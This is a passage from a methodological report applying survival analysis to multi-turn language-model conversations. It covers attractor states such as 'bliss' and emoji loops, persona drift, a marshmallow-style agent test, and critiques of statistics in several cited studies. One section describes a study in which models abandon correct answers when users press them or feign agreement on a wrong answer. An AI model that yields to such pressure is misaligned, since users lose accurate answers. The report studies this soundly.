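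The median time to an event can easily fall after the last observed step, as it did in the largest survival analysis of this kind, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). The study adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child may eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model states whether it waits or eats, and eating ends the run. Eating is a single act rather than a lasting change in behavior, but the same statistics apply. In 84,540 runs with eight models, 82.4% waited to the end, according to the paper's summary figure, so the overall median lies beyond step 20.

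The paper still lists a median of 17.0 steps among its overall results and describes it as the median for the 17.6% of runs that ended in eating. This doesn't fit the reported average of 16.47 steps, which includes the runs that never ended in eating, counted up to the horizon. If those runs count as 20 steps, they alone contribute 16.5, about the whole average. If the steps are numbered from 0 and those runs count as 19, they contribute 15.7, so the runs that ended in eating did so at step 4.6 on average, and half of them can't have lasted to step 17. The 17.0 is probably an average of separate medians from the 512 combinations of model and condition, with a number near the horizon entered wherever the median was not reached.

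The restricted mean survival time avoids this difficulty because it exists whether or not half of the conversations converge. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as average survival from time 0 to a specified point. For conversations, it is the average of the event turn when every conversation that passes the horizon counts as *H*. It equals the area under the survival curve:

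$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[\min(T, H)\bigr] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} S(t)$$

In the constructed data, *S* is 1 for the six values from *t* = 0 to 5, then 0.90 for three, 0.70 for three, and so on. The sum is

$$6 + 3(0.90) + 3(0.70) + 2(0.583) + 4(0.467) + 4(0.35) + 8(0.233) = 17.1$$

compared with 12.9 if the unfinished dialogues are dropped. The calculation can also be done by hand without the curve. The six dialogues that were still running after turn 11 lasted 21 turns on average, counting the last two as 30. Replace the 11 with 21, average all ten numbers, and the result is again 17.1.

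This measure distinguishes models that look identical at the horizon. The constructed models A and B from the first section have the same share of conversations without the event at turn 30, but their restricted means are 14.9 and 28.4 turns.

Restricted means are comparable only if they use the same horizon. When one model has fewer turns than the others, the comparison has to stop at the shortest horizon. In the debates by Ko and Geiping, this was the 10 turns that Claude Opus 4.5 had. The other models' later turns can still appear in their own curves.

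### Why the conversation stopped

Kaplan-Meier estimates are correct only if the conversations that stop at a given turn would have gone on to converge at the same rate as those that continue. Schuessler, Sverdrup and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes*, call the usual form of this assumption strong and impossible to test. Testing it would require data from the turns that nobody observed. Whether it is plausible depends on why the conversations stopped, so researchers should record the reason for each one.

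A horizon fixed in advance is usually harmless because it applies to every conversation regardless of content. Telling the models about it can matter, though, since they may start saying goodbye as the last turn approaches. The marshmallow experiment is an extreme case, because the prompt states the horizon and the second marshmallow arrives when the conversation reaches it.

Budgets are harmless if the experimenter uses them to choose the number of conversations or a common horizon before starting. A token budget for each conversation is riskier, because conversations with long messages stop after fewer turns and message length is often related to drift. A model's context limit, the most text it can process at once, has the same effect. A dialogue that fills its messages with thousands of spiral emoji will reach the limit quickly, while one that shrinks to single emoji may never reach it.

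The error can be large. In a made-up example, suppose that 100 conversations have long messages and a constant hazard of 0.10 per turn, and another 100 have short messages and a hazard of 0.02. Without a context limit, 29% of all 200 would still not have had the event after turn 30. If the limit stops all the long ones after turn 10, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 39%, because from turn 11 on it applies the short conversations' hazard to the missing long ones too.

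If the limit had stopped only half of the long conversations, and for reasons unrelated to drift, the researcher could count each remaining long one twice. This method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting, brings the estimate back to 29% in this example. It fails when no long conversations remain. Schuessler and colleagues therefore require that every kind of case has some chance of remaining under observation up to the horizon, and they recommend a shorter horizon when this condition isn't met. In the example, the estimate for turn 10 (58%) is correct without any weights.

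When a conversation ends in an error or a refusal, researchers need to read the transcript. Server failures at random times are harmless, although it is still better to run the conversation again from the stored text. A content filter blocks a message because of its content, which may be the behaviour under study. A refusal by the model can itself be the event being measured. For example, a study of how long a model keeps up an assigned role should probably count a refusal to continue as the end of the role.

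When the reason for stopping is unknown, the researcher can calculate results under the two most extreme assumptions about when the conversation would have converged. The constructed dialogue that stopped at turn 11 might have converged at turn 12 or not at all by turn 30. In the first case, the survival function at turn 30 is 0.20 and the restricted mean is 16.2 turns. In the second, they are 0.30 and 18.0 turns. The gap between the two survival estimates always equals the share of conversations that stopped early, so the method is useful when one in ten stopped early but almost useless when half did.

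A sensitivity check gives a narrower range. For instance, if the researcher assumes that the stopped dialogue would have had double or half the hazard of the others from then on, the survival function at turn 30 is between 0.21 and 0.26. No data support the choice of factor, so it is best to report how large the factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

### When the models can leave

A conversation that ends with a farewell differs from one cut off by a server error, because there is no later turn at which it would have converged that the experimenter failed to observe. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as any event that makes it impossible for the event of interest to occur. In medicine, this is often death from another cause.

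When Anthropic gave two instances of Claude Opus 4 the option to end their dialogue at any time, they ended it after about 7 turns on average. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage that most dialogues without that option reached by turn 30.

Treating these exits as ordinary censoring would be a poor choice because it assumes that instances that leave at turn 7 would have reached the bliss state at the same rate as those that stay. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence between competing events "untestable and unjustifiable". In the dialogues without an exit, profuse gratitude was the last stage before bliss, so the instances that left after it may have been closer to bliss than those still discussing philosophy. If so, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would put convergence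 too late.

Cumulative incidence, the probability that a conversation has reached the event of interest by a given turn, doesn't need this assumption. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain the calculation in two steps. First, count both kinds of event and estimate the survival function for having had neither, $S_{\text{any}}$. Then take the probability of still being in the conversation just before each turn, multiply it by the hazard of the event of interest, and add up the products:

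$$F_{\text{bliss}}(t) = \sum_{u \le t} S_{\text{any}}(u-1)\,h_{\text{bliss}}(u)$$

In the constructed data below, 100 self-interactions have an exit option and a horizon of 30 turns.

| Turn | Still talking before it | Leave | Reach bliss | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0.40 × 10/40 = 0.10 |
| 15 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 × 10/20 = 0.10 |

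By turn 30, 20% of conversations have reached bliss, 70% have ended without reaching it, and 10% are still going. If the conversations that ended are treated as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method gives a survival probability of (1 − 10/40) × (1 − 10/20) = 0.375, which puts the bliss rate at 62.5%.

| Estimate | By turn 30 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence of bliss | 20% | How many conversations reach bliss if the models can leave? |
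| One minus Kaplan-Meier, exits censored | 62.5% | How many would reach it if nobody could leave, assuming that leavers resemble stayers? |
| Bliss or exit, whichever comes first | 90% | How many have either converged or ended? |

A company that wants to know how often its users will see the bliss state needs the first estimate, because some of its users' conversations will also end early. A researcher who studies what a model tends towards may prefer the second, but that estimate depends heavily on its assumption about the conversations that ended early. If all of them would have gone on to reach bliss, the rate without early exits would be 90%, and if none of them would have, it would be 20%.

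The gap is usually smaller in medicine. Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, compared the two methods on 84,843 hip replacements in Denmark, with implant failure as the event and death as the competing event. After ten years, when 18.4% of patients had died, the estimated failure rate was 8.5% with the Kaplan-Meier method and 7.2% with cumulative incidence. They consider the higher figure more useful to a patient deciding about surgery, who wants to know how long the implant lasts while they are alive, and the lower figure more suitable for planning a health service.

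Running an experiment without exits, as Anthropic did, is a better way to find out what would happen in a world without them. But the definition in Young and colleagues assumes only that someone has "somehow eliminated" the competing event, and with a language model an experimenter could do that by leaving out the exit option, forbidding goodbyes, or passing farewells on as ordinary messages. Mythos Preview's circular farewells suggest that having no way to end a conversation can produce an attractor state of its own. Some of the bliss in Opus 4's dialogues may likewise be what the model writes when a conversation is over but has to go on. Anthropic's two experiments are consistent with this but don't test it.

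An exit option can also distort a comparison. Suppose a new training method makes the constructed model leave sooner, so that 80 of 100 conversations end at turn 7, up from 60, and the rest behave in the same proportions as before. The share that reaches bliss falls from 20% to 10%, while the Kaplan-Meier figure remains at 62.5%. In the terms of Young and colleagues, the method has a total effect on bliss but no direct effect, because it makes exits more frequent without changing the tendency towards bliss. Reporting the cumulative incidence of exits next to that of bliss makes this visible.

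The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of conversation. Anthropic let Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users in 18 categories. It did so most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for violations of privacy, and least often when they asked about coding, legal questions or explanations of concepts. A study that treated these exits as censored would observe coding conversations for longer than abusive ones, and the abusive conversations that remained would be an unusual selection. Such exits also occur in ordinary use, since Anthropic allows Claude to end rare conversations with persistently abusive users.

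Data sets often contain both competing events and ordinary censoring. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* has an example with 478 patients, where the event of interest is death in hospital. One analysis treats discharge home as a competing event and transfer to another facility as censoring. For conversations, researchers could similarly treat farewells as competing events and server errors as censoring, and standard software can handle both in one analysis.

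### Rival end states

Attractor states can also compete with each other. If a model can settle into either bliss or an exchange of single emoji, and stays where it settles, reaching one prevents it from reaching the other. In a constructed example with a hazard of 0.06 per turn for bliss and 0.02 for emoji, 69% of conversations have reached bliss by turn 30, 23% have reached emoji, and 8% have reached neither.

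Suppose a developer now removes the bliss state and changes nothing else. The share of conversations that reach the emoji state rises to $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or 45%. The hazard is still 0.02 per turn, but more conversations reach the emoji state because fewer settle elsewhere first. Someone who compared only the shares would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model twice as prone to emoji. To tell whether the hazard has changed, the researcher needs to estimate it separately for each end state, which requires knowing the turn at which each conversation settled.

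Emoji endings could have become more common between generations of Claude partly because another end state disappeared. The bliss pattern went from 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations to none in later models, several of which often end in single emoji. Removing a permanent end state can redirect only the conversations that used to settle there, so losing the bliss pattern can add at most 32 percentage points to another state's share. For Sonnet 4.6, 66% of conversations ended in emoji exchanges. If fewer than 34% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended that way, the later model must also have become more prone to emoji exchanges.

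Conversations between two different models may often have competing end states, because each model tends towards its own. In Ko and Geiping's set-up, a debate between Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite might settle into Haiku's comments about the conversation or into the flattery that Gemini encourages. If Haiku's pattern usually appears first, Gemini's will be rare in these debates even if it would have appeared a few turns later.

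End states are competing outcomes only if reaching one rules out the others. Mythos Preview moved from serial stories to single emoji in the experiment with repeated "hi" messages, so the stories delayed the emoji but did not prevent them. When one state can follow another, the analysis should record the turn at which each occurs, because stopping the recording at the first end state would make successive states look like competing ones.

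### Beyond the last observed turn

Kaplan-Meier curves end at the horizon. To draw conclusions about turn 60 from 30 turns of data, the researcher has to assume how the hazard continues after turn 30, and different assumptions can fit the observed turns about equally well.

The ten constructed dialogues have 7 events in 161 observed turns, so a constant hazard would be about 0.043 per turn. At that rate, 26% of dialogues would be free of the event at turn 30, close to the estimate of 23%, and 7% would be at turn 60. If some dialogues never converge, the figure at turn 60 could still be 23%. The absence of events after turn 22 is weak evidence for this, because only two dialogues were left by then, and with a constant hazard both would get through the remaining eight turns without an event about half the time.

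In the marshmallow experiment, extrapolating from the first step would have greatly overestimated how many runs ended in eating. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 6.2% of runs ended that way at the first step. If that hazard had continued, 72% would have done so by step 20, but only 17.6% did. A high initial hazard often falls simply because runs differ, and those most prone to the event have it first, leaving the more resistant ones. Extrapolation can also underestimate later risk. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second period of risk late in the run, which someone who stopped at step 10 could not have foreseen.

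Predicting the near future of a single conversation is more promising. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies a survival model to attempts to talk language models into contradicting themselves. In most of the conversations that failed, the survival model gave a warning several turns before the first inconsistent answer, with a modest number of false alarms. However, such a monitor predicts events at turns for which the researchers have data, so its success doesn't show that a model fitted to 30 turns is correct at turn 60. *Time-To-Inconsistency* also found that the risk changes during a conversation, which is a reason to distrust the assumption of a constant hazard.

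Without an assumption about the hazard, the data provide only bounds. In the constructed example, the survival function is 0.23 at turn 30 and can't increase, so at turn 60 it lies between 0 and 0.23. The restricted mean to turn 60 lies between 17.3 turns, if the remaining dialogues all converge at turn 31, and 24.1, if none converges. These bounds may be enough to compare two models. If a second model's restricted mean to turn 60 were at least 30, the second model would be slower to converge in this sample whatever happened after turn 30.

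Before extrapolating, a researcher can test the method on existing turns by fitting the hazard to the first 15 and predicting turn 30. A poor prediction rules the method out, but a good one is only weak support because the hazard could still change after turn 30.

The best remedy for conversations between models is to continue them from the stored transcripts, provided the same models are still available. A random sample can be enough. The first section gave two hazards, one constant and one delayed, that fit Mythos Preview's circular farewells equally well. If Anthropic randomly picked 30 of the roughly 90 conversations that had not ended in circular farewells and continued them to turn 60, about 16 should start circling under the constant hazard and about 27 under the delayed one. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, so continuing 30 conversations would probably show which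 hazard is right, which can't be determined from the 200 endings alone.

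## What does modelling the hazard turn by turn add?

A regression that predicts the hazard at each turn can separate the effects of model, temperature and opening prompt. It can also include things that change during a conversation, such as what the partner has just written, which a Kaplan-Meier curve does not account for. Each Kaplan-Meier curve describes one group of conversations, so a researcher would need a curve for every combination of model, temperature and opening prompt to separate their effects, and most of these groups would be too small to be useful.

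### One row per turn at risk

*Simultaneous Estimation and Model Choice for Big Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (Müller, Umlauf and colleagues, 2025) explains how to set up such a regression. The researcher first turns each conversation into rows of data, one for every turn at which the event could still have happened. The outcome is 1 in the row where the event happens and 0 in all the others. In the constructed example below, dialogue 1 drifts at turn 3, and a server error stops dialogue 2 after turn 2.

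| Dialogue | Turn | Opening | Partner has already drifted | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Talk freely | no | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Talk freely | no | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | Talk freely | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Fix a program | no | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Fix a program | no | 0 |

A censored dialogue simply has no more rows. The reason it stopped matters as much as it does for a Kaplan-Meier curve.

The ten constructed dialogues from the previous section give 161 rows, seven of which contain an event. Their constant hazard is therefore 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.088. The interval is wide for 161 rows because the precision depends almost entirely on the number of events.

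Turns of one transcript are usually not separate observations, but here it is legitimate to give each its own row. The probability that a dialogue drifts at turn 12 is

$$\Pr(T = 12) = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(11))\;h(12)$$

which is the product of the probabilities of its twelve rows. Each dialogue therefore counts once, however long it is. The dialogues do have to be independent of each other, given whatever the regression includes.

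For run *r* of model *i* with partner *j* from opening *k*, the full regression is

$$\log\frac{h_{ijkr}(t)}{1-h_{ijkr}(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta^\top x_{ijkr}(t) + u_k + v_{ij}$$

The left side, called the logit, is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the hazard between 0 and 1. The turn effect $\alpha_t$ describes how the hazard changes over the conversation. The covariates *x* are measured influences such as temperature, $u_k$ adjusts for the opening, and $v_{ij}$ adjusts for the pair of models.

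Raising a covariate by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a hazard of 0.05, to 0.095, but raises a hazard of 0.30 only to 0.46. An odds ratio is therefore close to a hazard ratio only when the event is rare at each turn.

With a separate $\alpha_t$ for every turn and no covariates, the regression reproduces the Kaplan-Meier hazards. In the ten dialogues this means a hazard of zero at the 24 turns without an event, which is implausible. It is more sensible to estimate one hazard for each block of turns, which gives 3/94 (0.032) in turns 1 to 10, 3/45 (0.067) in turns 11 to 20 and 1/22 (0.045) in turns 21 to 30. Differences this large would arise by chance about two times in three if the true hazard were constant, so there is no reason here to prefer three blocks to one. Müller and colleagues fit a smooth curve instead, which suits larger data sets.

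For research on drift, the main benefit of modelling the hazard turn by turn is that it can include covariates that change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position relative to its usual manner depends mostly on the latest user message. Researchers could add a column recording whether that message asked the model about its own nature, and test whether such questions also make drift happen earlier. The covariates in each row may include only what was known before the model wrote its message for that turn. Breaking this rule can reverse a result, as an example below shows.

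*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical advice to users who say they intend to treat themselves, reports probabilities that are close to hazards without fitting a regression. It gives the probability of unsafe guidance at the second turn after a safe first answer, and at the third turn after two safe answers. These are not quite hazards, because the denominators exclude conversations in which an earlier answer got the intermediate label "leaky", even if no unsafe guidance has yet occurred. The study computes confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios, keeping all turns and all eight models together, which is a good way to handle conversations that share an opening.

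### Mixed openings can make the hazard appear to fall

Suppose half of the openings lead to a hazard of 0.20 at every turn and the other half to a hazard of 0.02. A researcher runs 100 dialogues of each kind and analyses them together.

| Turn | Prone dialogues left | Resistant dialogues left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 41 | 92 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 13 | 83 | 0.045 |
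| 20 | 1 | 68 | 0.024 |

The pooled hazard falls by nearly four fifths, even though no dialogue became more stable as it went on. The dialogues most prone to drift drifted early, so those that remained were increasingly the resistant ones.

If the dialogues still running at some turn have constant hazards with average $\bar h$ and variance *V*, the average at the next turn is

$$\bar h - \frac{V}{1-\bar h}$$

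From turn 1 to turn 2, the pooled hazard in the example falls by 0.009, which is the variance of the hazards (0.0081) divided by the share of dialogues that survive turn 1 (0.89). Since a variance can't be negative, mixing dialogues with constant hazards can lower the pooled hazard but never raise it. A rise is therefore stronger evidence of change within dialogues than a fall. In the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a late second period of risk that selection can't explain, so the hazard must have risen within at least some of their runs. The high risk at the first step, followed by a long quiet period, could be due to selection, a real change or both.

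Some hazards really do fall over time. In the repetition loops that Farid studied, the event is escape from the loop. The score gap that keeps the model in the loop was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops and in 35 of 37 Pythia-160M loops. The hazard of escape therefore falls within the same loop, so selection does not explain the fall.

The regression includes $u_k$ to separate the two explanations. Statisticians call it a random effect because, as in the earlier equation for the event turn, they treat the openings as random draws, usually from a normal distribution. In the constructed example, the standard deviation of $u_k$ is 1.25 on the logit scale, and including it would make the estimated turn effect approximately flat. Estimating a separate coefficient for each opening is less reliable, because an opening whose runs never drifted would get an estimated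 hazard of exactly zero. A random effect pulls such extreme estimates towards the average.

In a regression with random effects, the hazard at the average logit also differs from the average hazard. An opening halfway between the two kinds on the logit scale has a hazard of 0.067, but the average hazard across the openings is 0.11. Estimating how often users will see drift requires the second figure.

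Random effects for openings can't account for differences between runs of the same opening. An unusual third message may make one run far more prone to drift than the others, and each run has only one event turn from which to estimate this. A study of patients couldn't get past this limit, but a researcher studying language models can copy a transcript that is still free of drift after turn 10 and continue it ten times with new seeds. If the hazard has fallen for every conversation, all transcripts continued this way should drift at similar rates. In the constructed example, however, about two in 20 transcripts would be prone to drift, and nine of the ten copies of each would drift by turn 20, compared with two of ten for the other transcripts.

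The pair effect $v_{ij}$ works the same way. With only a few named models, it is better to give each pair its own coefficient, because six pairs are too few to estimate a population variance well.

### Multiplying the hazard or stretching time

Two older kinds of regression are common in survival analysis. The Cox proportional hazards model, named after the statistician David Cox, is

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

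where $h_0$ is the hazard when *x* is zero and can have any shape. Here $e^\beta$ is the hazard ratio, and the Cox model assumes that it is the same at every turn. An accelerated failure time model describes the event turn itself:

$$\log T = \mu + \theta x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise. The acceleration factor $e^\theta$ stretches or shrinks time. A factor of 2 means that everything takes twice as long.

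When the hazard is constant and small, halving it has almost the same effect as doubling the time to drift. The effects differ when drift starts late. The delayed hazard that would fit Mythos Preview's circular farewells is zero for 20 turns and 7.7% per turn afterwards, which gives a median event turn of 29. A hazard ratio of 0.5 moves the median to turn 38, because it leaves the first 20 turns unchanged. An acceleration factor of 2 also doubles those 20 turns, so the median moves to turn 58.

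Speech models are a good example of stretched time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studies models that listen and speak at once. These begin coherently but may later repeat themselves, fall silent or produce gibberish. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only a recent window of the conversation in memory, normally about four minutes. When Kim and colleagues varied the window's length, gibberish began after about 2.7 window lengths and silence after about 1.6, so doubling the window roughly doubled the time to either. Repetition showed no clear relation to the window's length.

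The gibberish appears because, in a long conversation, the window eventually discards the memory's first entry, which was always present during training. When the researchers kept that one entry, none of the tested runs produced gibberish. No acceleration factor describes this well, because keeping the entry prevented the gibberish rather than delaying it, at least for as long as the tests lasted.

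Kim and colleagues treated a run as right-censored when it filled its memory. Unlike censoring at a context limit in text conversations, this is harmless, because these speech models use memory at a steady rate even while listening and reach the limit at about the same time in every run.

The discrete-time regression is usually the most convenient choice for conversations counted in turns. Cox developed his model for continuous time, where two events rarely coincide, but in a study with 200 dialogues of 30 turns, many dialogues will have the event on the same turn. If the hazards are small, the interpretation hardly differs between the two models.

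Both regressions can mislead by summarising an effect that changes over time in one number. Of the constructed models in the first section, A can drift only at turns 6 to 10 and B only at turns 26 to 30. A Cox model fitted to equal numbers of dialogues from each would give a hazard ratio of about 1.75, although A's hazard is not 1.75 times B's at any turn. Estimating separate effects for early and late turns would reveal the problem, as would plotting the two survival curves.

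Mixed openings can also break proportionality. Suppose a new training method halves every hazard in the earlier example, from 0.20 to 0.10 and from 0.02 to 0.01. If the researcher ignores the openings, the pooled hazard ratio is 0.50 at turn 1, 0.82 at turn 10 and 0.95 at turn 20. The method's effect seems to fade, even though it halves each dialogue's hazard at every turn. This happens because the old version loses its prone dialogues sooner, so by turn 20 its remaining dialogues are more resistant than the new version's. A developer who saw the pooled ratios might waste time trying to make the effect last longer. Including the openings in the regression recovers the ratio of about one half.

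A simple comparison doesn't always need a regression. *SaFeR-Steer* used only Kaplan-Meier curves to compare a base model with a safety-trained version at two model sizes, and the trained version kept its advantage across different safety thresholds. If both versions start from the same openings and no dialogue stops early, a regression on the training method alone would add little to these curves.

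### Conversations that may never converge

Some conversations may have no prospect of converging. If a share π of them never will, the survival function is

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_c(t)$$

where $S_c$ applies to those that eventually converge. Statisticians call this a cure model, because in medicine the share π consists of patients who will never relapse. It separates two things a training method could do, which are to make more conversations immune and to slow down the rest.

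The share π is hard to estimate. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, both without chat training, continue each other's text from 50 opening sentences. Within 25 exchanges, 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. Perhaps 30% of such conversations never converge, but a constant hazard of 4.7% per exchange would also leave 30% unconverged after 25 exchanges, and only 9% after 50.

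Maiti and colleagues report that repetition began early in some conversations and in the final few exchanges in others. The late onsets count against a settled group of 15, because if everything that could converge had already done so, no new repetition should have begun in the last exchanges. They did not fit a hazard model, and because they ran each opening sentence only once, even the exact turns at which repetition began couldn't show whether a sentence was resistant or had avoided repetition by chance.

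A long run without an event is only weak evidence that the event will never happen. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts until they declared the result finished, normally with a limit of 20 rewrites. Two Claude models declared it finished in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model was still elaborating. But if GPT-4o had a 0.5% chance of stopping at each version, 60% of runs would get that far.

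One condition of the same study gives at least some reason to expect that a run would never end. When asked to make itself happier, Gemini-3 Pro wrote a series of personas, such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each new persona criticised the one before, and the main ones returned every four or five versions. By Stroganov's criterion these runs never converged. A judge looking for recurring patterns might say that they converged early, on the cycle, so π depends on the criterion, just as the event turn does.

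To estimate π with any confidence, the experimenter needs a survival curve that stays flat for many turns while many conversations are still running.

### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

Li, Krishnan and Padman used Cox, accelerated failure time and other survival models in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They put 700 questions to nine models and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing the model to change its answer, sometimes only by asking whether it was sure, and sometimes by claiming expertise or pretending that a wrong answer had been agreed. The event in the survival models is the first incorrect answer, and the data cover 36,951 turns.

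The study's most surprising claim is that abrupt drift is catastrophic, while gradual drift is protective because models adapt to it. Unlike this report, the study defines drift as the distance between the embeddings of one user message and the next. The experimenters wrote these messages, so this distance doesn't measure how the model's own behaviour has changed. A large jump between two messages was associated with a higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, was associated with a lower hazard.

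If the distances are in raw units, the ratio of 4.7 compares jumps that differ by a whole unit, and a difference of 0.2 would correspond to a ratio of only 1.4. The follow-ups come from eight templates, so the size of a jump partly identifies the template. Two of the templates suggest a specific wrong answer, so the apparent effect of jumps may be partly an effect of what the messages contain.

The protective effect has a simpler explanation in the accelerated failure time models, which predict a conversation's event turn from summaries of its drift. A conversation has to survive to accumulate drift. If every message were 0.5 away from the previous one, a conversation that failed at turn 2 would have accumulated 0.5, and one that lasted until turn 8 would have accumulated 3.5. Total drift would then predict survival perfectly even if drift had no effect. This is called immortal-time bias,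 after the period in which a subject must have been event-free to qualify for a high exposure. The study sets cumulative drift to zero at turn 1, so every conversation that fails at that turn counts as having none.

The bias arises if the summaries end when the model fails. That seems likely, because 36,951 is not a multiple of eight, so the conversations can't all have contributed eight turns. In the accelerated models, cumulative drift lengthens survival by an estimated factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The researchers take the agreement between these models and the Cox models as evidence that the effect is not an artefact, but it is weak evidence if the bias is present.

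The Cox models avoid this problem because, at each turn, they compare only conversations that have lasted equally long, but selection can still bias them. In a constructed example, 100 prone conversations have a hazard of 0.4 after a large jump and 0.1 after a small one, while 100 resistant conversations have hazards of 0.04 and 0.01. A large jump at turn 2 leaves 60 prone and 96 resistant conversations, while a small one leaves 90 and 99. If everyone then receives a small jump at turn 3, the hazard is 0.045 in the group with more accumulated drift and 0.053 in the group with less. Past drift therefore appears protective, with a hazard ratio of about 0.84, although no conversation has adapted.

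A fair test would randomly assign large or small jumps to the early turns, make the later messages identical, and compare the complete survival curves, including the failures that the early jumps cause. Random effects for the questions would also help, since each question went to all nine models and some are presumably easier to abandon. The study clusters its standard errors by conversation, which doesn't account for these differences between questions.

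The study's own risk groups seem to contradict the claim that cumulative drift is protective. The study describes high-risk conversations as the top quarter by cumulative drift and gives them a median survival of 4.2 rounds, against nearly eight for the low-risk group. If cumulative drift were protective, the top quarter should have lasted longest. The most likely explanation is that the study misdescribes how the groups were formed. The medians differ slightly between the statistical models, which would not happen if the same conversations had been grouped by the same measured quantity each time, so the groups were probably based on each model's predicted risk. Cumulative drift could also be harmful by itself but protective after adjustment for the latest jump. In either case, the data don't establish that cumulative drift is protective.

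The scores also make the comparison between the statistical models look clearer than it is. All of the models rank conversations well, correctly predicting which of two conversations fails first about 85 to 87% of the time. The accelerated models have much better Brier scores, averaging about 0.18 over eight rounds, compared with about 0.34 for the Cox models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

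However, the Cox scores exceed 0.25 from round 3 and reach about 0.45 by round 8. Predicting the overall survival share without any covariates would do better, so something other than non-proportional hazards is probably wrong, perhaps the way the predictions handle covariates that change over time. One accelerated model has a score of 0.000 at round 8, which is too good for a real forecast. Either the summaries contain information about how long each conversation lasted, or the scoring counts every conversation as over by round 8.

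The test of proportionality is more convincing. It checks whether a covariate predicts events better or worse as the conversation proceeds. In the basic Cox model, the effect of jumps changed over the turns (p = 0.032). There was stronger evidence that differences between models in their sensitivity to drift also changed (p = 0.003 in the larger Cox model). Cumulative drift passed the test, but this means only that its hazard ratio is roughly stable, and selection can also produce a stable ratio.

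The warning system from the previous section uses one of the accelerated models. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of failing conversations, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of those that never failed. An alarm based only on jumps gave early alerts in 62% of failing conversations and false alerts in 32% of the others. These figures come from 140 conversations, although a fifth of the full data should contain more than 900. They are promising if each alert used only the messages up to that point.

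### What 84,540 marshmallow runs can support

Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the discrete-time regression directly, with a separate effect for each of the 20 steps. Telling the agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating at each step by 8.65, and telling it that it was a senior multiplied them by 5.60. An agent with no stated liking for marshmallows had 0.24 times the odds of one that craved them. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised the odds by 10%.

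These ratios are averages over eight quite different models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 account for 57% of the 13,780 labelled explanations for eating, while GPT-4o-mini accounts for only 15 explanations. The regression therefore describes the first two models much better than the third. It also gives all models the same pattern of risk over the steps, shifted up or down, even though the paper finds that some models have a flat hazard, some have an early peak, and some have a second rise near the end. Removing the personas mainly flattened the early peak, so the factor of 8.65 for children is probably too low for the first steps and too high for later ones.

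Another table in the paper supports the previous section's conclusion that the published median of 17 steps is an average of separate medians. It lists 16.97 and 16.99 for agents with and without a view of their peers, and labels these figures as means across experimental conditions. The headline share of 17.6% who ate also seems to be an average of separate shares, because the paper counts 14,025 runs that ended in eating, which is 16.6% of the 84,540 runs.

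In half of the conditions, agents could see what their peers had done, so their decisions may not be independent. On average, this visibility made no difference to the hazard (an odds ratio of 0.99), but the average could hide opposite effects in different groups. Seeing others wait could make agents in one group more likely to wait, while seeing others eat could make agents in another more likely to eat. About 5% of the explanations in these conditions mention the behaviour of others, so there was some influence. The regression as described has no random effect for groups and no other correction for this dependence.

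With constructed groups of ten agents and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the true standard errors would be about 1.4 times the reported ones. The persona effects are far too large for this to matter. With about 14,000 events, the factor of 1.10 for compulsory self-questioning is about 5.5 standard errors from no effect. The true standard errors would have to be nearly three times as large for chance to explain it.

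The experiment also shows a selection effect. Within a group, the share of peers who have eaten can only grow, but the average share seen by agents still waiting sometimes fell from one step to the next. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that agents surrounded by eaters were more likely to eat and drop out, so the remaining agents came from more patient groups.

The small number of prompts is a more serious limit. Each combination of model and condition has about 165 runs, but the prompts were fixed. The child persona therefore appears to have had only one wording, and the results don't show what would happen with a different description of a child. Estimating a random effect for wording would require several versions of each persona.

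### Applying the method to self-interactions

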